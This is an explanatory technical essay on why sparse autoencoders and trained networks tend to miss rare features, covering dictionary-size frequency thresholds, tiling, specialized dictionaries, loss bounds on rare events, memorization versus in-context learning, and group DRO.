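Researchers can also look for rare features in a model's activations. They usually use a sparse autoencoder, a second network that learns to reconstruct the activations using only a few units at a time from a large dictionary. Shi and colleagues call these units latents, because researchers still have to establish whether each one corresponds to a feature of the model. Common concepts are much more likely than rare ones to have their own latents. But the autoencoder, like the model, learns by lowering an average loss, so a rare concept may lack a latent even if the model represents it well.

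### A second average loss

Templeton, Conerly and colleagues (2024), in *Scaling Monosemanticity*, studied Claude 3 Sonnet, at the time Anthropic's medium-sized language model. They recorded its activations halfway through the network and trained autoencoders to rebuild them. For an activation vector $x$, latent $i$ has the activation

$$f_i(x)=\mathrm{ReLU}(w_i\cdot x+b_i),$$

which is zero unless $x$ points far enough in the direction $w_i$. Each active latent then contributes a direction $d_i$ to the reconstruction:

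$$\hat x=c+\sum_i f_i(x)\,d_i .$$

Training adjusts the directions and the offsets $b_i$ and $c$ to minimize

$$\mathcal L=\mathbb E\Bigl[\lVert x-\hat x\rVert^2+\lambda\sum_i f_i(x)\,\lVert d_i\rVert\Bigr].$$

The first term is the reconstruction error, and the second penalizes activity, which keeps most latents at zero. In these dictionaries, fewer than 300 latents were active on an average token.

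Because $\mathcal L$ is an average over tokens, a latent lowers it in proportion to how often its feature occurs. Michaud, Gorton and McGrath (2025), in *Understanding sparse autoencoder scaling in the presence of feature manifolds*, work out the simplest case. They assume that feature $i$ is active on a fraction $p_i$ of tokens, always with strength 1, and that all features are at right angles to one another. Each time a feature occurs, it adds 1 to the loss if it has no latent, but only the penalty $\lambda$ if it has one. A latent for feature $i$ therefore lowers the average loss by $p_i(1-\lambda)$, and the best dictionary of $N$ latents covers the $N$ most frequent features. If frequencies fall with rank as $i^{-(1+\alpha)}$, the avoidable loss falls as $N^{-\alpha}$, as in the quanta model.

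If $\lambda$ is below 1, this saving is positive for every feature, however rare. A rare feature is left out only because there are too few latents for all the features. *On the Limits of Sparse Autoencoders* (2025) proves a related result for features so sparse that two are almost never active at once. If the dictionary has at least as many latents as features, and no two feature directions have a positive overlap, an autoencoder that recovers every feature achieves the lowest loss.

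Training may not reach that optimum. A latent that stops firing receives little gradient and may never recover. Templeton and colleagues counted a latent as dead if it didn't fire on any of 10 million tokens at the end of training, and most latents in their largest dictionary were dead by this test. The test may also count some working latents as dead, since a latent that fires on one token in 100 million has about a 90% chance of not firing in that sample.

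### The frequency at which a concept gets a latent

To find out which concepts had latents, Templeton and colleagues chose 100 to 200 concepts in each of four categories: chemical elements, cities, animals, and fruits and vegetables. They picked concepts with unambiguous one-word names and a wide range of frequencies. For each concept, they gave the model a prompt that named it and took the five latents most active on the last token. Claude described what each latent responded to, and a person judged whether the description singled out the concept. For example, a latent for "mid-20th century physicists, especially Richard Feynman" would barely count as a latent for Feynman, and one for "mid-20th century physicists" wouldn't count.

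Elements that text mentions often almost always had a latent, while those it rarely mentions usually didn't. Larger dictionaries covered rarer concepts, and the threshold was similar in all four categories. In each dictionary, the frequency at which a concept had an even chance of its own latent was slightly below one over the number of live latents:

| Latents in the dictionary | Share that were dead | Live latents | One over the number of live latents |
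|---|---|---|---|
| 1 million | 2% | About 1 million | 1 in 1 million |
| 4 million | 35% | About 2.7 million | 1 in 2.7 million |
| 34 million | 65% | About 12 million | 1 in 12 million |

When they multiplied each concept's frequency by the number of live latents, the curves for the three dictionaries roughly coincided.

Templeton and colleagues used this relation to estimate what learning a much rarer concept would require. If a concept appears once in a billion tokens and the threshold is about $1/N$, then $N$ has to be about a billion, which is 85 times the number of live latents in their largest dictionary. If each latent also needs a fixed number of examples, the training data must grow 85-fold too. Computation grows with the number of latents times the amount of data, so it would rise about 7,000-fold.

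This estimate extends the trend far beyond the elevenfold range of live latents that Templeton and colleagues tested. The relation also doesn't show that a shortage of latents sets the threshold, because the largest dictionary had about 22 million dead latents that training had failed to use for rarer concepts. They expected better training methods to reduce the number of dead latents.

They suggest that Zipf's law might explain the relation, since a dictionary that covers the $N$ most common concepts would then have a threshold proportional to $1/N$. If frequencies fell as steeply as in the quanta model with $\alpha=0.5$, the same increase in live latents would have lowered the threshold about 40-fold instead of 11-fold.

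Frequency also seems to matter in dictionaries for image models. *Evaluating the Interpretability of Sparse Autoencoders with Concept Annotations* (2026) matched latents to labelled properties of birds. For purple underparts, a rare property, the match retrieved four images, none of which showed a bird with purple underparts.

### Missing latents and "dark matter"

Claude 3 Sonnet could list every London borough and name dozens of streets in many of them, but in their largest dictionary, Templeton and colleagues found latents for only about 60% of the boroughs. So a missing latent doesn't show that the model lacks the knowledge. The reconstruction may still contain the information, spread across several latents. In their example, a latent for large cities that aren't capitals and another for places in New York State would together identify New York City.

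Chris Olah estimated how many features sparse autoencoders were missing in a note for Anthropic's *Circuits Updates* (2024). The largest dictionary had latents for some of San Francisco's neighbourhoods, but Claude also knew about small coffee shops and street intersections there. Olah reasoned that each neighbourhood must contain at least a hundred such places, which suggests that there are at least a hundred times as many features as the dictionary had found, each correspondingly rarer. There might also be very sparse features for individual memorized passages.

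Olah calls these unseen features a kind of "dark matter". They could make up the vast majority of a network's features, although each would matter less because it is rarely needed. Larger dictionaries reveal increasingly rare features, but those below some frequency may stay out of reach without a method that is orders of magnitude more efficient.

The argument assumes that a model has a separate feature for each place it knows. But as in the New York example, a model might identify a coffee shop through a combination of features for cafés, a neighbourhood and a name. It would then know about far more places than it has features. Olah presents the idea as a possibility, and Anthropic describes the collection as preliminary thoughts.

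It is also unclear whether the threshold reflects a concept's frequency in the autoencoder's training data or in Sonnet's. Templeton and colleagues trained their autoencoders on a mixture of text very similar to Sonnet's, so the same concepts were rare in both. A rare concept could lack a latent because Sonnet represented it poorly, or because the autoencoder saw too few examples of a feature that Sonnet did have. The borough result shows that gaps in Sonnet's knowledge can't be the whole explanation, but it doesn't measure how much each cause contributes.

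### Many latents on one common feature

Some features have more than one dimension. Language models tend to arrange the days of the week in a circle, with Tuesday between Monday and Wednesday. An autoencoder can cover the plane of the circle with a few latents that are active in various combinations, or it can use many latents that each fire only on a short arc. Michaud, Gorton and McGrath call the second arrangement tiling. When they trained autoencoders on points from a circle, finer tilings lowered the loss slightly, and the circle could use dozens of latents before the loss stopped improving.

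These extra latents could otherwise have gone to rare features. To estimate the cost, Michaud, Gorton and McGrath apply Brill's allocation model, with latents as the units of capacity. A feature with $n$ latents adds $n^{-\beta}$ to the loss each time it occurs, so a small $\beta$ means that each feature keeps improving slowly as it gets more latents. When $\beta$ is larger than $\alpha$, the number of features covered grows in proportion to $N$. When $\beta$ is smaller than $\alpha$, it grows only as

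$$D(N)\propto N^{(1+\beta)/(1+\alpha)} .$$

With $\alpha=0.5$ and $\beta=0.05$, a dictionary with ten times as many latents would cover only five times as many features.

A single feature that keeps improving as it gets more latents can take up most of a dictionary. In one simulation, Michaud, Gorton and McGrath gave only the most common feature this property, while every other feature needed exactly one latent. With $\alpha=0.5$ and a much smaller $\beta$, a dictionary of 100 million latents covered only 3 million features.

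We can check this number by comparing what one more latent saves in each place. On the common feature, which already has $n$ latents, it saves about $p_1\beta n^{-(1+\beta)}$. On the next uncovered feature, at rank $D$, it saves $p_1D^{-(1+\alpha)}$. In the best allocation, these are equal:

$$D^{1+\alpha}=\frac{n^{1+\beta}}{\beta}.$$

If $\beta=0.05$ and the common feature has 97 million latents, $D$ is about 2.9 million. The frequency cutoff is then about 200 times higher than it would be if each of the 100 million latents covered a different feature.

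Tiling could also explain the threshold in Claude 3 Sonnet. When $\beta$ is below $\alpha$, the frequency of the last feature covered falls as $D^{-(1+\alpha)}$, which is proportional to $N^{-(1+\beta)}$. If $\beta$ is small, this is nearly proportional to $1/N$, whatever $\alpha$ is. The measured threshold therefore fits both Zipf's law without tiling and steeper frequencies with a lot of tiling.

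Michaud, Gorton and McGrath don't know which case applies to real autoencoders, because that depends on two numbers nobody has measured well. They tried to estimate $\alpha$ from how often latents fire in two sparse autoencoders from Gemma Scope, an open collection for Google's Gemma 2 models. Firing frequency scaled as rank to a power between $-0.57$ and $-0.74$. They take this to suggest that $\alpha$ is between about 0.5 and 0.7, but in their model the power is $-(1+\alpha)$, so the measured values would make $\alpha$ negative. Latents can also fire at different frequencies from the features, especially if latents tile.

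$\beta$ depends on the shape of the feature. On hollow spheres with six to eight dimensions, it was roughly 0.05, and the higher-dimensional spheres could take up at least 10,000 latents without the loss levelling off. When the points also varied in distance from the centre, the loss levelled off after about two latents per dimension. Michaud, Gorton and McGrath think this case is more realistic, because features in real models vary in intensity. They consider this probably the best argument that tiling doesn't take up most latents in practice.

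If latents tiled a feature densely, many of them would point in almost the same direction as a neighbour. Few latents in Gemma Scope did. Some dictionaries had between 10 and 100 latents nearly parallel to their nearest neighbour, but in the dictionary the researchers checked, those neighbours were all dead. In an image network, a substantial share of latents had near-parallel neighbours, though some may have been duplicates.

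Bhalla, Fel and colleagues (2026), in *Do Sparse Autoencoders Capture Concept Manifolds?*, found that a Llama model with 8 billion parameters arranges ages, temperatures, days and colours along curves. When they moved the model's activations smoothly along one of these curves, its predictions also changed smoothly. The autoencoders represented the curves inefficiently, mixing the two ways, with some latents responding to a whole curve and others to parts of it. This is evidence that real dictionaries use extra latents for some common features, but not that most latents are used this way.

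### Changing the data or the loss

One way to learn rare features without a billion latents is to train an autoencoder on text where they are more common. Muhamed, Diab and Smith (2024), in *Decoding Dark Matter*, call the result a specialized sparse autoencoder. They started with an existing dictionary of 16,384 latents for Gemma 2B, a small open language model. To specialize it in physics, they searched a general collection of web text for passages similar to a 9,200-token sample from physics papers, then trained the dictionary further on the 13.9 million tokens they found. For comparison, they trained another copy of the dictionary further on the whole web collection.

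To test coverage, they listed the ten tokens whose probability each latent raised most, then counted how many of the tokens in physics papers appeared on at least one list. The specialized dictionary covered a much larger share of the rare tokens, many of which were physics terms. When they replaced Gemma's activations with the autoencoders' reconstructions, the specialized dictionary also preserved more of Gemma's ability to predict physics text. Searching for passages with a similar meaning worked better than searching for shared keywords.

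Both dictionaries came from the same language model, so only the autoencoder's data can explain the difference. This suggests that part of the frequency threshold comes from the autoencoder rather than the model. But the test is indirect, because a latent can raise the probability of a physics term without representing the concept.

Another experiment used specialized dictionaries to remove gender information from a classifier of professions. The classifier had been trained only on biographies of male professors and female nurses, so gender predicted profession perfectly. The researchers used five biographies to retrieve 8 million tokens of related text, then trained the dictionaries further on that text. Accuracy on the worst-classified group was 12.5% higher after removing the gender-related latents of these dictionaries than after doing the same with general dictionaries.

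Muhamed and colleagues also changed the loss itself. Instead of the mean over a batch of $M$ examples with losses $l_1,\dots,l_M$, they minimized

$$\frac1t\log\left(\frac1M\sum_{j=1}^{M}e^{t\,l_j}\right).$$

The tilted loss approaches the ordinary mean as $t$ approaches zero, and the largest loss in the batch as $t$ grows. Suppose that 999 examples have a loss of 0.1 and one has a loss of 5. The mean is about 0.105, and the high-loss example has a weight of 0.1% in the gradient. At $t=1$, its weight is about 12%. At $t=5$, the tilted loss is 3.6, and nearly all of the gradient comes from that one example.

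With large values of $t$, the dictionaries covered more rare concepts, but their latents gave less precise control over individual ones. A high loss doesn't always mean that a useful rare feature is missing, because noise is also hard to reconstruct. Liu and colleagues met a similar problem when they weighted a language model's tokens by their loss. The search for related text needs examples to start from, so it can help researchers study a rare disturbance they already know about, but not one that nobody has thought of.

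Chen, Sheen and colleagues (2025), in *Taming Polysemanticity in LLMs*, tried to cover common and rare features in a single dictionary. They divided the latents into groups and gave each group a target for how often its latents should fire. The first group's target might be 10% of inputs, and each later group's target is half the previous one. If a latent fires more often than its target, the algorithm lowers its offset $b_i$ so that it responds to fewer inputs, and if it hardly fires, the algorithm raises the offset. They argue that a single target for all latents could suppress rare features or overwhelm common ones.

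A simpler version of the algorithm provably recovers every feature if the data follow the paper's statistical model. On a language model with 1.5 billion parameters, the version with groups reconstructed activations about as well as the best existing methods and learned more consistent latents across runs. But the algorithm raised the offset of any latent that fired on fewer than one input in a million, which pushes latents for features rarer than that to respond to other things as well.

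### Do other dictionaries contain the same latents?

A latent that appears in only one training run may be an accident of that run. Song, Muhamed and colleagues (2025), in *Position*, trained several dictionaries on the same activations, from a Pythia model with 160 million parameters, but with different random starting values. They paired the latents of two dictionaries one to one, so as to make the average similarity between paired directions as high as possible. A similarity of 1 means that two latents have the same direction. For the best type of autoencoder, the average was about 0.80, but it depended strongly on how often the latents fired:

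| How often the latent fires per million tokens | Number of latents | Average similarity between runs |
|---|---|---|
| 0.1 to 2.4 | 127 | 0.51 |
| 2.4 to 54 | 2,542 | 0.74 |
| 54 to 1,200 | 10,013 | 0.84 |
| 1,200 to 26,700 | 3,548 | 0.89 |
| 26,700 to 592,200 | 33 | 0.96 |

Pairs of latents with higher similarity scores also tended to respond to more similar things. When a language model compared descriptions of paired latents on a scale from 1 to 10, pairs with a similarity above 0.58 scored 8.3 on average, and those below it scored 4.1 or less. The rarest latents had an average similarity of 0.51, so many of them probably had no real counterpart in the other run. They had relatively few examples to learn from, since a latent in the rarest group would fire only about 50 to 1,200 times in the 500 million tokens of training.

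Song and colleagues explain the pattern by how a dictionary divides its latents among features. They generated synthetic data from 800 known features, sorted into ten equal clusters whose frequencies followed Zipf's law, and trained a dictionary of only 80 latents on it. The number of latents for a cluster grew as roughly the 1.4 power of its frequency, so common clusters got more latents than their frequency alone would predict. By this rule, the most common cluster gets about 38 latents for its 80 features, while the rarest, a tenth as frequent, gets one or two. With so few latents, a dictionary can't recover the rare features individually, and what it learns in their place can differ from run to run.

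Bhalla and colleagues point out that curved features could also cause instability. Two dictionaries can divide the same curve at different points and both describe it well, so their latents differ even though the model's feature is the same. *Diminishing Returns of Data in Sparse Autoencoders* (2026) notes that even when a latent has a clear best match in another dictionary, the two directions can be only moderately similar.

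A latent that rarely fires may not represent a rare concept either. *Open Source Replication & Commentary on Anthropic's Dictionary Learning Paper* describes an early dictionary in which more than half of the latents fired on fewer than one input in 10,000. Nearly all of these had the same encoder direction, $w_i$, and on one input 95% of them fired together. Counting rarely active latents would therefore greatly overestimate the number of rare features in that dictionary.

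Many researchers also doubt that larger dictionaries mainly add new concepts. *Attribution-Guided Distillation of Matryoshka Sparse Autoencoders* (2025) summarizes evidence that the extra latents are often more selective versions of existing ones. For example, a general latent for numbers may stop firing on dates once dates have their own latent. Templeton and colleagues found both more selective latents and new ones. One latent for San Francisco in their smallest dictionary became two in the next and eleven in the largest, but the two larger dictionaries also had latents for earthquakes that were unlike any nearby latent in the smallest.

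Peng, Kleinberg and Garg (2026) argue in *A Testable Theory of Atomic Features* that models have a fixed set of underlying features, called atoms, and that larger dictionaries recover more of them, starting with the most common. They trained dictionaries of 512 to 131,072 latents on two embedding models, which turn a whole text into a single vector. About 70% of the directions in dictionaries of 4,096 latents had a close match in every larger dictionary, and common features were more likely to persist than rare ones. Dictionaries trained on different collections of text shared 26% to 59% of their directions. For principal component analysis, a standard method that doesn't look for sparse features, the share was at most 15% and usually near zero.

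Their theory also predicts that general features which disappear as a dictionary grows should return when it becomes large enough. A small dictionary had a latent for words beginning with "a". In a medium-sized one, separate latents for "ab", "ap" and "as" responded to many of these words instead, but the largest had both the general latent and the specific ones. The general latent no longer disappeared when Peng and colleagues let more latents be active at once in the smaller dictionaries. Some of the splitting that other researchers observed may therefore come from allowing too few active latents rather than from the size of the dictionary.

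The theory gives a much weaker guarantee for rare features. If $T(m)$ is the combined frequency of all atoms after the $m$ most common, a dictionary of $m$ latents with nearly the lowest possible loss recovers atom $i$ when

$$p_i\ge C\,T(m),$$

where $C$ is a constant. As in the quanta model, the combined frequency of the tail can be far greater than that of any single feature in it. If frequencies fall as the 1.5 power of rank, the guarantee covers a number of atoms proportional to the cube root of $m$. Apart from the constant, that is only about 100 atoms for a dictionary of a million latents. In simulations, dictionaries recovered a much larger share, so the bound is probably far too cautious. Peng and colleagues have yet to test the theory on activations from inside a language model, where Templeton and colleagues measured their threshold.

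## What a network of a given size can bring to a rare disturbance

A feature missing from a sparse autoencoder's dictionary isn't enough to tell us whether the model can handle a rare disturbance. The model's behaviour is better evidence, but researchers usually report it as an average, which can be good even if the model fails on rare events, as a short calculation shows.

### The bound on a rare event

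Let $x_k$ be the network's excess loss on inputs of kind $k$, meaning its average loss on them minus the lowest average loss that any predictor could reach. This excess is never negative. Suppose that the average excess over all inputs is at most $e$, and that a rare event has probability $p$ and excess loss $x$. Then

$$p\,x\le\sum_k p_k\,x_k\le e,\qquad\text{so}\qquad x\le\frac{e}{p}.$$

If $e$ is 0.001 nats and $p$ is 0.00001, the excess loss on the event can be as high as 100 nats. It reaches that limit if the network has no excess loss on anything else.

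A network that guesses evenly among 50,000 tokens has a loss of 10.8 nats. Guessing this way whenever a one-in-100,000 event occurred would add about 0.0001 nats to the average loss, a ninth of what the bound allows. The bound falls below 10.8 nats only for events more common than about one in 11,000 inputs. Guaranteeing an excess of at most 1 nat on the one-in-100,000 event would require an average excess of 0.00001 nats or less.

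The same reasoning applies to success rates. A system that fails on one task in a thousand could fail every time under any condition that occurs in at most one task in a thousand.

The bound holds only if we compare the network with the best possible predictor. If we compare it with another model, the network may do better on common inputs, and these gains could hide an even larger loss on the event. Nobody knows the lowest possible loss for ordinary text, so $e$ is uncertain.

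### What successful behaviour can prove about structure

Some theorems conclude from an agent's success that it must have a certain internal structure. In *Selection Theorems*, Wentworth (2021) uses the title phrase for results about which kinds of agent a process such as evolution or training will favour in a broad class of environments. Selection theorems are a research programme, and whether each theorem applies to rare disturbances depends on its definition of success.

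An early example is Conant and Ashby's good regulator theorem, which is often taken to mean that anything that controls a system well must contain a model of it. Wentworth argues in *Fixing The Good Regulator Theorem* (2021) that the proof shows much less, since a regulator that simply copies its input would count as a model. In Wentworth's corrected version, the regulator receives information in two rounds and has to store a summary of the first. The second round determines which of many "games" it has to play. The summary must then match the probabilities that a perfect reasoner would assign to the states of the system, provided that:

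- the regulator's decisions are exactly optimal;
- the summary contains as little information as possible;
- for any two different sets of probabilities, at least one game calls for different play.

An exactly optimal network has $e=0$, so $e/p$ is zero for every event that can happen. But no trained network is exactly optimal, and the argument does not cover events much rarer than the remaining error.

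Richens, Abel and colleagues (2025), in *General agents contain world models*, allow some failure. They consider agents that pursue goals made up of as many as $n$ steps in an environment that they can observe fully. For every such goal, the agent's chance of success must be at least $1-\delta$ times the best possible chance. They prove that an observer could then work out the environment's transition probabilities from the agent's choices alone. The observer offers the agent two bets about repeated attempts at the same action. One is that a certain outcome will occur at most $k$ times, and the other is that it will occur more often. The value of $k$ at which the agent switches bets reveals roughly how likely the outcome is. If the true probability is $P$, the error is at most

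$$\sqrt{\frac{2P(1-P)}{(n-1)(1-\delta)}} .$$

The condition applies to each goal separately, so success on common goals can't make up for failure on a rare one. Even so, Richens and colleagues point out that the agent doesn't need to learn low-probability transitions. With $P=0.00001$, $\delta=0.1$ and $n=100$, the permitted error is about 0.0005, or 47 times the probability, so the agent could act as if the transition never happened. For the permitted error to be smaller than the probability, the agent would have to succeed at goals with about 220,000 steps.

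They also tested agents that succeeded only on average, in a random environment with 20 states and five actions. At every level of training, the agents failed completely on some goals, but the method still recovered the transition probabilities with a low average error. Agents that performed well on average therefore had models that were accurate on average, though not necessarily for any particular transition. *General Agents Contain World Models, even under Partial Observability and Stochasticity* (2026) extends the theorem to agents that see only part of their environment, using only goals with two alternatives.

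Nayebi (2026), in *What Capable Agents Must Know*, proves theorems that assume only a low average regret, which is the shortfall from the best possible chance of success. One of them concerns memory. Suppose that two histories end with the same observation, but only one of them included a warning sign. If a bet on what happens next would probably win after one history and probably lose after the other, an agent that remembers both histories identically must sometimes bet wrongly. Let such bets belong to a group that makes up a fraction $p_i$ of all tests, and let the average regret be $\bar\delta$. The share of cases in that group in which the agent's memory confuses such histories is then at most

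$$\frac{2\bar\delta}{p_i\,c(\gamma)},\qquad c(\gamma)=\frac{4\gamma}{1+2\gamma},$$

where $\gamma$ measures how far the odds are from even. This is the $e/p$ bound with an extra constant. If the average regret is 0.001 and the odds are 90 to 10 ($\gamma=0.4$), the limit is above 100% for any group that makes up less than one in 440 tests. The theorem then places no constraint on what the agent remembers.

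Another of Nayebi's theorems gives every transition equal weight, however rarely it occurs in the world. This helps rare transitions, but the average error can still be small when one of them is completely wrong. An environment with 20 states and five actions has 2,000 possible transitions, so if one is completely wrong and the rest are exactly right, the average error is 0.0005.

A theorem can cover a rare disturbance if its definition of success includes situations in which the disturbance is common. *Robust agents learn causal world models* (Richens and Everitt, 2024) proves that an agent must have learned an approximate causal model if it has low regret in each of a large set of altered environments, including ones where an intervention forces a variable to take a chosen value. The model may still miss weak causal relations. If one of these environments forces the disturbance to occur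 every time, its rarity in training no longer weakens the bound. But a low training loss is evidence only about performance in the training environment, where the disturbance is rare.

### Four possible responses

Suppose that a network controls a pump, and a valve sticks, which almost never happened in training. The network might respond in any of these ways:

- **Default response.** It does what it would do in the most similar common situation and keeps pumping. It has no structure for stuck valves.
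- **Dedicated mechanism.** It has learned from earlier examples of stuck valves to shut the pump down.
- **General mechanism.** It has learned in ordinary operation to reduce the flow whenever pressure rises, whatever the cause.
- **Adaptation from context.** It has a recent log in which an operator dealt with a stuck valve, and it does the same.

Any of these could turn out to be the right action, so one success doesn't show which of them the network used. Researchers can separate them by changing the training data, the disturbance or the context:

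| Response | Retrain without examples of this disturbance | Test a new variant, with no help in the context | Change the relevant part of the context |
|---|---|---|---|
| Default | No change | Same action as in the similar common situation | No change |
| Dedicated | The network loses the response | Fails unless the variant closely resembles a known one | No change |
| General | Little change | Succeeds if the rule covers the variant | No change |
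| Context | Little change | Fails | The action changes with the context |

A network may also mix these responses, for example by using the context to choose among memorized answers. Finding the disturbance's features inside the network isn't enough to identify a mechanism, because a network can represent features that it doesn't use or that interfere with one another.

Network size matters most for dedicated mechanisms. Each one takes up capacity that the network could use for something more common, so the frequency cutoff applies to it directly. A wide network is also better at keeping what it learns from widely spaced examples. General and context-based mechanisms reduce the loss on common inputs too, so a network may have room for them even if it has no room for a mechanism dedicated to the disturbance.

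### One family or a million variants

The frequency of a disturbance depends on what we count as the same disturbance. A family of disturbances with a total frequency of one in 10 million appears 100,000 times in a trillion training examples. If one rule gives the right response to every member of the family, the network has 100,000 examples of that rule.

Now suppose the family consists of a million equally common variants, each of which needs its own unrelated response. Each variant appears 0.1 times on average. About 905,000 never appear, 90,000 appear once and 5,000 appear more than once. Even if the network could memorize the response to a variant from a single example, it could handle only 9.5% of future disturbances. Doubling the frequency of one variant would raise its expected count from 0.1 to 0.2, while a shared rule would raise the number of useful examples for each variant from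 0.1 to 100,000. Whether one rule covers the family therefore matters far more than the frequency of any single variant.

Memorization covers more of the family if some variants are much more common than others. If their frequencies follow Zipf's law, the most common variant appears about 7,000 times. A network that needs 100 examples of each variant could then memorize about 70 of them, which together make up a third of future disturbances. To handle the other two-thirds, it would still need a shared rule or the context.

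A network may fail to learn even a shared rule, because the rule's utility is still very low and a small network may not keep it between examples. The network is more likely to learn the rule if common situations also require it.

### Dedicated memory for rare cases

Feldman argued in *Does Learning Require Memorization?* (2019) that memorizing rare cases may be necessary for nearly optimal performance. A learner has memorized an example's label if it predicts that label after training on the example but probably wouldn't have predicted it without that example. This is the same test as retraining without a disturbance. *An Empirical Study of Memorization in NLP* (2022) checked the theory on language tasks. Because retraining for each example takes a lot of compute, it used influence functions to estimate how a training example affects the model's predictions.

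In Feldman's theory, the main obstacle to accuracy is too little data on rare and atypical cases, rather than label errors. A case that appears once may be the only example of a rare group, and other members of that group may appear later. If there are many such groups, a learner that ignores single examples loses a lot of accuracy. In the family with a million equally common variants, about 95% of the variants that appear at all appear exactly once, so almost everything that memorization could contribute there comes from single examples.

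The argument is about average error, so it applies to the tail as a whole, not to any particular example. The survey *Trustworthy Machine Learning via Memorization and the Granular Long-Tail* (2025) describes another proof that learners must memorize single examples, but cautions that it is unclear how closely the theoretical settings resemble typical data sets.

Memorizing single examples also has drawbacks. According to *SoK* (2023), another survey, a learner has no statistical way during training to tell a mislabelled example from a useful example of a rare group, and many of the tail examples that models memorize have no significant effect on any test case. A network that memorizes one response to a rare disturbance will therefore also memorize wrong or useless ones, and with noisy data this can do more harm than good.

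Memory can be more useful if the network can combine what it has memorized. *Memorizing Long-tail Data Can Help Generalization Through Composition* (2025) argues that memorizing rare examples can help a model with new combinations of their features. Suppose the million variants are all the combinations of 1,000 faults with 1,000 locations. Each fault and each location then appears about 100 times, though most combinations never appear. A network that memorized the faults and locations and had a general way of combining them could respond to all million variants.

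### Handling rare classes from context

A network does not need to remember the disturbance if the context contains the answer. Chan, Santoro and colleagues (2022), in *Data Distributional Properties Drive Emergent In-Context Learning in Transformers*, studied when networks learn to use context this way. They used Omniglot, which contains 20 drawings of each of 1,623 handwritten characters from many alphabets. They gave the network eight labeled drawings and then a ninth to label.

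Each class kept the same label throughout training, so the network could store the labels in its weights. In "bursty" sequences, it could also find the answer in the context, because three of the eight labelled drawings came from the same class as the ninth. After training, two tests separated these strategies:

- To test learning from context, they took two classes that the network had never seen and labelled them 0 and 1 at random for each sequence. Guessing gives an accuracy of 50%.
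- To test learning in the weights, they used familiar classes but left the class of the ninth drawing out of the context. Guessing usually gives an accuracy of one in 1,600.

Networks learned from context only if the training data were bursty and contained many classes. With more classes, and so fewer examples of each, they relied more on context and less on their weights. When the researchers held the number of examples per class constant, the network trained on 1,600 classes was still much slower to store labels in its weights. Learning from context worked nearly as well for new classes as for those in the training data, so it hardly depended on how often a class had appeared.

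In these experiments, networks used one strategy at the expense of the other. To get both in the same network, Chan and colleagues rotated and reflected the drawings to make 12,800 classes, whose frequencies followed a power law. With an exponent of 1, as in Zipf's law, the ten most common classes make up about 29% of draws, and the rarest class makes up about one draw in 128,000. The network stored the labels of those ten classes and also learned from context. With steeper distributions, networks stored the common labels but lost the ability to learn from context.

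With every exponent tested, accuracy on classes outside the ten most common was no better than guessing when the context didn't contain the answer, so the networks never memorized the rare classes. Yet a network could label a class it had never seen from a few examples in the context. Each rare class appeared too seldom for the network to memorize it, but together the rare classes provided many examples for learning one procedure that works for all of them.

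This is good evidence that a network can handle rare cases without dedicated structure for each, but the conditions were favourable. In training, 90% of sequences were bursty, so the context usually contained labelled examples of the right class. A network has nothing to copy when a disturbance occurs without warning and the context contains neither an example nor an instruction. Architecture also matters, since recurrent networks of the same size never did better than guessing on the test of learning from context.

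Further training can remove the ability to learn from context. Singh, Moskovitz and colleagues (2025), in *Strategy Coopetition Explains the Emergence and Transience of In-Context Learning*, trained small transformers on similar sequences with only two labelled drawings. The networks learned from context early on, then gradually switched to a mixed strategy in which they recalled a drawing's training label but gave it as the answer only if it appeared somewhere in the context.

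To detect the switch, Singh and colleagues swapped the two labels in the context. Early in training, the networks mostly gave the label shown in the context. By the end, they gave the label learned in training every time. When the right label appeared next to the wrong drawing, they still chose it 98.7% of the time. Both strategies give the right answer on ordinary training sequences, so accuracy there wouldn't reveal the change. But a network that has switched can't handle a new class, because it has no stored label to look for.

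The two strategies also help each other. They share most of the network's second layer, and the switch happens mainly in the first layer. When the researchers shuffled the labels between sequences, so that only learning from context could work, networks learned much more slowly than when both strategies worked. If the mixed strategy had already fully formed, learning from context never appeared.

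Singh and colleagues made learning from context last by placing the exact drawing to be labelled in the context, instead of another drawing of the same character. This made matching easier and removed the mixed strategy's advantage. The change also worked in a 12-layer transformer. For a rare disturbance, this result suggests that a network is more likely to keep using context if the context often contains a close match to the current situation.

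Depending on the task, networks can shift from relying on context to relying on memory stored in their weights, or the reverse. *An evolutionary perspective on modes of learning in Transformers* (2025) found a shift to memory on Omniglot and a shift to context on a task where networks had to fit sine curves, especially when the cues in the context were reliable. *In-Context Learning Strategies Emerge Rationally* (2025) explains such shifts as a trade-off between how much a solution lowers the loss and how complex it is. A memorizing solution can replace a simpler general one if it lowers the training loss further, even though the general one works better on new cases.

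A network's design also affects the balance between using context and learning in the weights. *How Depth Growth and Looping Shape In-Context Learning in Language Models* (2026) compared ordinary transformers with looped ones, which run the same layers several times, and with ones that gained layers during training. On Omniglot, both alternatives relied more on context than an ordinary transformer of the same effective depth. This could weaken learning in the weights in looped models, but the models that gained layers seemed to keep both abilities. *Reconciling In-Context and In-Weight Learning via Dual Representation Space Encoding* (2026) proposes separate representation spaces as another way to keep both. Two networks with the same number of parameters might therefore handle the same rare disturbance differently.

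### Changing the weights in the loss

Sagawa, Hashimoto and colleagues (2019), in *Distributionally Robust Neural Networks for Group Shifts*, tested two ways of giving rare groups more weight in the loss. Upweighting samples every group equally often, whatever its size. Group distributionally robust optimization, or group DRO, instead minimizes the loss of whichever group is doing worst:

$$\min_\theta\ \max_g\ L_g(\theta),$$

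where $L_g$ is the average loss on group $g$ and $\theta$ stands for the network's parameters. The algorithm keeps a weight for each group and raises it when that group's loss is high. If the worst group's excess loss is at most $e$, so is every other group's, and there is no need to divide by $p$.

Each data set contained a cue that was usually, but not always, right. In Waterbirds, most water birds appeared in front of water and most land birds in front of land. In CelebA, a collection of celebrity photographs, few of the people with blond hair were men. In MultiNLI, where the task is to say how two sentences are related, words such as "never" usually went with a contradiction. The rarest group in each had the unusual combination, such as a water bird in front of land. After the researchers tuned each method, accuracy on the worst group was as follows, with average accuracy in brackets:

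| Data set | Training examples in the rarest group | Ordinary training | Upweighting | Group DRO |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Waterbirds | 56 of 4,795 | 63.7% (97.0%) | 88.0% (95.1%) | 91.4% (93.5%) |
| CelebA | 1,387 of 162,770 | 47.8% (94.9%) | 83.3% (92.9%) | 88.9% (92.9%) |
| MultiNLI | 1,521 of 206,175 | 66.4% (82.8%) | 64.8% (81.2%) | 77.7% (81.4%) |

Group DRO raised accuracy on the worst group in every case but lowered average accuracy by 1.4 to 3.5 percentage points. On Waterbirds, the average error more than doubled, from 3.0% to 6.5%. We would expect this trade-off if ordinary training neglects rare groups because they contribute little to the average.

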